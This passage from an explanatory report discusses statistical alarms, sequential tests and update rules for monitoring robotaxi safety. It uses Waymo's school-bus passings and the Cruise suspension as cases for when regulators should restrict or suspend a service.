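Adding up the chances for 16 or more events gives about 5%, so an alarm at 16 would sound falsely about once in 20 years. The table compares this alarm with a lower and a higher one.

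| Alarm at | Sounds if risk is unchanged | Sounds if risk rises by 50% | Sounds if risk doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 events | 14% | 64% | 93% |
| 16 events | 5% | 43% | 84% |
| 18 events | 1.4% | 25% | 70% |

A year without an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed. With the alarm set at 16, a regulator would probably miss a 50% rise in serious events in the first year. If the rise lasted three years, the chance of at least one alarm would be 82%, but by then the fleet would have caused about 15 extra serious events.

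A rise in events is much easier to detect when the baseline is high. If the baseline is 100 events a year, an alarm set at 118 sounds falsely about 4% of the time. It almost always detects a 50% rise, but detects a 20% rise only about 59% of the time. If the baseline is one event a year, an alarm set at four would miss a doubling in six years out of seven.

For rare harms, a regulator can add alarms for leading measures, which produce more data. In October 2026, the European Commission told the UN group how well two such measures distinguished crashes from normal driving in a large set of recordings of American drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The first score means that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, following distance would correctly identify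 the crash about 88% of the time. The recordings were of human drivers, so the scores may not hold for automated vehicles.

The false alarm rate also depends on an accurate baseline. If the correct figure was 12 events a year instead of 10, an alarm at 16 would sound in about 16% of years even though the fleet was no worse than the correct baseline. Monitoring many hazards or groups of people also adds false alarms. With 20 separate alarms like this one, all with accurate baselines, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a given year. An alarm should therefore start an investigation with a deadline rather than shut the service down automatically.

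### Checking every day

An annual count also delays any response until the end of the year. Checking the total more often allows an earlier response, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. Testing accumulating data ten times, at the usual 5% level each time, gives about a 19% chance of finding a difference that isn't there.

Sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, solve this problem by requiring stronger evidence at each check. To watch for a doubling of the baseline rate of 10 events a year, the regulator calculates

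L = 2^k × e^(−10t)

where k is the number of events so far and t is the time in years. L measures how many times more likely the record is if the risk has doubled than if it is unchanged. The alarm sounds when L reaches 20. If the risk is unchanged, the chance that this ever happens is at most one in 20, however long the fleet runs and however often anyone checks. If the fleet grows, the regulator replaces 10t with the number of events expected for the distance driven.

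Under this rule, the alarm would sound at 6 events after one month, 8 after three months, 12 after six months or 19 after a year. If the risk doubled on the first day, the alarm would have an even chance of sounding within about seven months.

The sequential test is less likely than the annual count to detect a doubling within a year (about 72% versus 84%), and it detects a 50% rise only about a quarter of the time. It is still probably the better choice for serious harm, because an early warning can prevent some of the year's injuries.

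A long good record can also delay the alarm. After three years with exactly 10 events each, L would be about one in 10,000. If a bad update then doubled the risk, the alarm would take about three more years to sound. Hospitals that monitor surgical deaths often use a variant called a cumulative sum chart, which never lets L fall below 1, so that good years cannot delay a warning. Such a chart will eventually sound a false alarm, and its designers have to choose how often they can tolerate one.

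### Does a new version inherit the old record?

Resetting the record after every update would make it nearly impossible to prove anything about a fleet whose software changes often. But if the whole record is carried over to each new version, a dangerous update can go unnoticed. Suppose a fleet has driven 270 million miles with 0.7 injury crashes per million. A new version then triples the rate for 10 million miles, causing 21 injury crashes instead of 7. The fleet's overall rate rises only from 0.70 to 0.75.

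A fairer test is to give the new version to half the cars and compare the two halves in the same cities and weeks. At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, about 17 million miles a month, each half would have about six injury crashes a month. If six is the baseline, an alarm set at 11 crashes in a month would detect a doubling about 65% of the time. This test is useful but slow for a company that updates its software every few weeks, and hundreds of cars would be running the new version during the test. Developers can reduce the danger by first running the update on recorded drives, then releasing it to a few cars and watching for near misses.

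After an update, the weight given to a vehicle's earlier safety record should depend on what changed. Correcting the map of one street gives little reason to doubt the record elsewhere. Retraining a neural network can change how the vehicle behaves anywhere, so the developer cannot limit testing to the situation it meant to improve. UN Regulation 156 already requires manufacturers to check whether a software update affects anything that the vehicle's approval covers. In Britain, some respondents wanted the safety principles to cover updates and re-authorisation after major changes.

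### A change plan approved in advance

The FDA can authorise a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device, and the manufacturer may then make the listed changes without a new application. Congress wrote these "predetermined change control plans" into law in December 2022, and the FDA published guidance in December 2024 on what it expects for AI.

The manufacturer must describe each change. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan must explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The manufacturer must choose the performance measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance, and test on data it did not use for training. If the new version fails, the manufacturer should not release it.

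The plan also needs an assessment of each change's benefits and risks, compared with the device before any changes, and of the changes' combined effect. This makes it harder for small losses to add up unnoticed. For the 510(k) procedure, Congress also requires manufacturers to compare a new device with the version of an older one that the FDA reviewed, not with a version changed later under a plan.

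The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider specified at the original assessment do not require a new assessment.

These plans work best for changes that a manufacturer can foresee and test on stored data. The stroke software might have to find at least 95% of strokes and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy patients. But passing this test would not show that patients recover better, since recovery also depends on what doctors do with the alerts, as the Copenhagen trial showed for cardiac arrests. For robotaxis, a plan could cover retraining for road signs in a new city, but a regulator would probably want a new application before the cars first drove in snow.

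### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers must normally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo robotaxi had not stayed stopped for one, according to Michigan Public (2025). That incident happened in Georgia, but the school district in Austin, Texas, had also counted 19 illegal passings by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year, as CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports.

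Waymo's record in Austin was good by the usual measures, with no serious-injury crashes and far fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. None of the school bus incidents involved a collision, so the federal order did not require Waymo to report them. NHTSA learned of the first incident from the media. The school district's buses have cameras that record vehicles passing them.

Waymo updated the software of 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, but the district reported at least three more passings after that, according to The Washington Times (2025). Waymo said the update had "meaningfully improved" its cars' performance. At the earlier rate of about five passings a month, the cars would have made about three in the 18 days to 5 December. If the update had removed 90% of the passings, the chance of three or more in that time would have been under 1%, assuming the cars drove about as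 much as before. The update might still have halved the rate, because there would then have been about a one-in-five chance of three or more.

In December, Waymo filed a formal recall for the update its cars already had. It declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

The next documented failure, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. An empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children, then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation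 Safety Board (NTSB). The board investigates accidents and can recommend changes but cannot enforce them.

A company can catch such failures sooner by attaching a measure to each important assumption in its safety case, as *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes. If Waymo's safety case depends on remote assistants recognising school buses, the company should measure how often they get this wrong. Britain has suggested that the UN group consider requirements for remote assistance, and NHTSA has listed it as a possible topic for new voluntary guidance.

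Waymo's chief safety officer said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, as five other vehicles passed the same bus during the January incident. To test the claim, a regulator would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered and how often human drivers pass such buses illegally. But even if the cars proved safer than human drivers, they would not meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver, because such a driver stops for the bus.

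### Restricting a service or suspending it

The school district's request raises the question of what would replace the system if it were stopped. A no-less-safe rule should specify this before an emergency. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, airlines could use other aircraft with much better safety records. If a city suspends its robotaxis, many passengers will travel with human drivers instead.

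Suppose Waymo drives a million miles a month in Austin, all of which human drivers would otherwise drive. Under the two Austin baselines that allow for unreported crashes, a full suspension would cause 1.6 to 2.7 more injury crashes a month. If Waymo instead stopped driving only while school buses were running, and this cut its mileage by a tenth, the increase would be 0.16 to 0.27 a month.

Either the restriction or a full suspension would prevent about five illegal passings a month by Waymo's cars. If a child's death counts as much as 50 injury crashes, the restriction is worthwhile when about one passing in 1,000 would kill a child, and a full suspension only when about one in 100 would. The 19 passings without a collision are too few to show whether the risk is that high, because they are compatible with a collision risk of up to about 15% per passing. The calculation also leaves out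 illegal passings by the human drivers who would take over, and counting them would weaken the case for both measures. Still, the restriction is justified at a tenth of the risk needed to justify a suspension, so a regulator could reasonably have imposed it until the passings stopped.

Other hazards are harder to confine to certain hours. In July 2026, NHTSA's head told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Fires can happen anywhere, but a regulator could require companies to clear their cars from the streets around a fire as soon as the fire service reports it. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the US government is also developing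 requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

Full suspension makes sense when the whole service has become more dangerous than what would replace it, or when a fault could affect every car at once and the company cannot quickly return to an older version. It can also be justified when a regulator no longer trusts the company's reports. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying in part that the company had misrepresented safety information. Without reliable information, the state could not have judged whether a narrower restriction was enough.

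US agencies must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply with the required practices. An automatic duty like this can cause harm if there is no safe replacement. In the control room, switching off the AI would be dangerous if call-takers were out of practice or the service had cut its staff. The authority could instead limit the AI to the types of call it handles well while the service brings in more people.

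A suspended system also produces no new evidence from real use, so its record can't improve enough to justify lifting the suspension. The regulator should instead specify which tests the developer must pass and, once the developer passes them, let a small part of the service restart under closer monitoring. For Waymo's school bus problem, the tests could be staged encounters with buses on a closed track, including some in which the remote assistant gives the wrong answer.
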